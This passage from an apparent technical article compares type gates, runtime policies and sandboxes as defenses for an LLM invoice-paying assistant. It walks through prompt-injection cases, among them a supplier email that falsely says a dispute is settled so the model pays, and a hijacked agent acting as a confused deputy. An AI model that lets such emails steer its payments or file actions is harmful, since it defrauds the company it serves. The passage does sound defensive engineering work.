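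In the last fault, the account and amount are correct, but the payment shouldn't be made yet. Suppose the assistant may either pay an invoice or hold it for a clerk. Norden Paper has delivered damaged paper, so the invoice should wait, but Norden Paper claims in an email that the dispute is over, and the model selects payment. An ordinary type gate, a policy that examines only names and arguments, and a sandbox that permits both tools would all allow the payment. A dispatcher that also checks the conversation's label, as in FIDES, would block it, but would also block a payment after an honest email. A better solution is to require a fact that the supplier doesn't control, such as a warehouse record that the company has accepted the goods. The payment function can take that record as a typed argument, or a policy can look it up.

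| Fault | Type gate | Runtime policy on names and arguments | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell syntax inside a file name | Stops it before the program runs | Stops it if a rule restricts the name | Limits the damage to writable files |
| Valid but fraudulent account number | Stops it if payment requires an endorsed account | Stops it if a rule checks the supplier's accounts | Doesn't stop it |
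| Generated code that deletes files outside its folder | Not in Python; yes in a language that restricts generated code | Unreliable | Stops it |
| Email that steers the choice between two permitted tools | Doesn't stop it unless types track implicit flows | Doesn't stop it unless it also checks labels or an independent fact | Doesn't stop it |

### What the checks cost and what they depend on

A type error appears while a programmer is still working on the code, when no user is waiting for a result. A sandbox or runtime policy reports a problem in the middle of a task, when the assistant may already have updated the database or sent an email. Kairos can discard file changes it has held, but it can't recall a request it has released.

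Each protection relies on different things being right:

| | Type gate | Runtime policy | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be right | The type checker, the declarations and the functions that create trusted values | The rules, the records they consult and the dispatcher that applies them | The kernel or virtual machine, the proxy and the configuration |
| Code that nobody can retype | Only calls that go through a typed wrapper | Works if the code's actions pass through the dispatcher | Works without changes |
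| Damage possible after a failure | Anything the sink can do | Anything the tool can do | Anything the user's account or the host machine can reach |

The last row shows the damage possible when each protection is used alone. If untrusted output gets past a type check inside a sandbox, it can reach only what the sandbox permits.

Untyped dependencies are the greatest practical problem for type gates. A library without type declarations may return values of type `Any`, which pass every Python gate, and its code may start a shell without calling the company's functions. Casts cause the same problem in the company's own code. A sandbox restricts the library without anyone having to read it. But Hempel and colleagues describe a hijacked agent in a sandbox as a *confused deputy*, which misuses permissions it legitimately has. The sandbox was set up to allow those actions, so it doesn't stop them.

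Some systems offer a narrower guarantee so that less has to be trusted. GAAP, which Stanley and colleagues built, stops an agent from disclosing private data without permission, even if an attacker controls the model and its input. It reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 10%. But it only controls who receives private data and doesn't check whether a payment goes to the right account.

Type checks on code that a programmer wrote add almost nothing to the running time, because most of the checking is done before the program runs. AgentSpec's rules take milliseconds. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request, far less than the time a model needs to reply. Extra model calls add more overhead. Kairos used 17.7% more tokens (the units of text that models process) when there was no attack. In tests by Sequeira and colleagues, an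 average run took 26.6 seconds with CaMeL and 4.3 seconds with Progent.

Lost usefulness is harder to compare. A type gate can rule out an entire feature, such as letting the model write arbitrary SQL. A sandbox without network access prevents a coding agent from downloading a package it needs. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo count unfinished tasks, but not features that a developer never built because the types made them too awkward.

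### Which protection to add first

For the invoice assistant, the sandbox should come first. The company can run the PDF converter and all model-written code in a separate process with no network access and no bank password. This takes little rewriting, covers libraries that nobody has checked, and limits the damage from mistakes in everything added later. The sandbox also makes the other protections harder to bypass. Generated Python could call the private payment function directly if it ran in the same process as the dispatcher, but from a separate process without the password it can only send the dispatcher a request.

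Type gates come next, starting with the database, converter, calculator and payment tool. They should be added before a detailed policy because they replace free-form commands with separate fields that policy rules can check. For example, a rule can compare a `supplier` with an `account`, but a policy for a tool that accepts any shell command can only filter commands.

The third step is a policy in the dispatcher that can check facts available only at run time, such as the supplier's account, the amount on the order, the warehouse record and the total paid that day. The types already require every payment to pass through the dispatcher, so the programmer can put these rules in one place.

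Labels, held actions and requests for human approval should come last. They can catch an email's influence on a decision that the earlier rules don't cover, but they interrupt legitimate work more often than the other defenses. If the payment rules already check the account and the delivery, the company can reserve them for unusual cases, such as a supplier's change of bank.

The most important defense may depend on the agent. A coding agent has to run commands that nobody could list in advance, so type checks do little for it. Most of its protection comes from the sandbox and from giving it few passwords. An assistant that pays invoices and never runs generated code gets less from a sandbox, because a thief can do the most harm through its access to the bank. The company could also ask the bank to set a daily payment limit, which would apply even if all the assistant's own checks failed.
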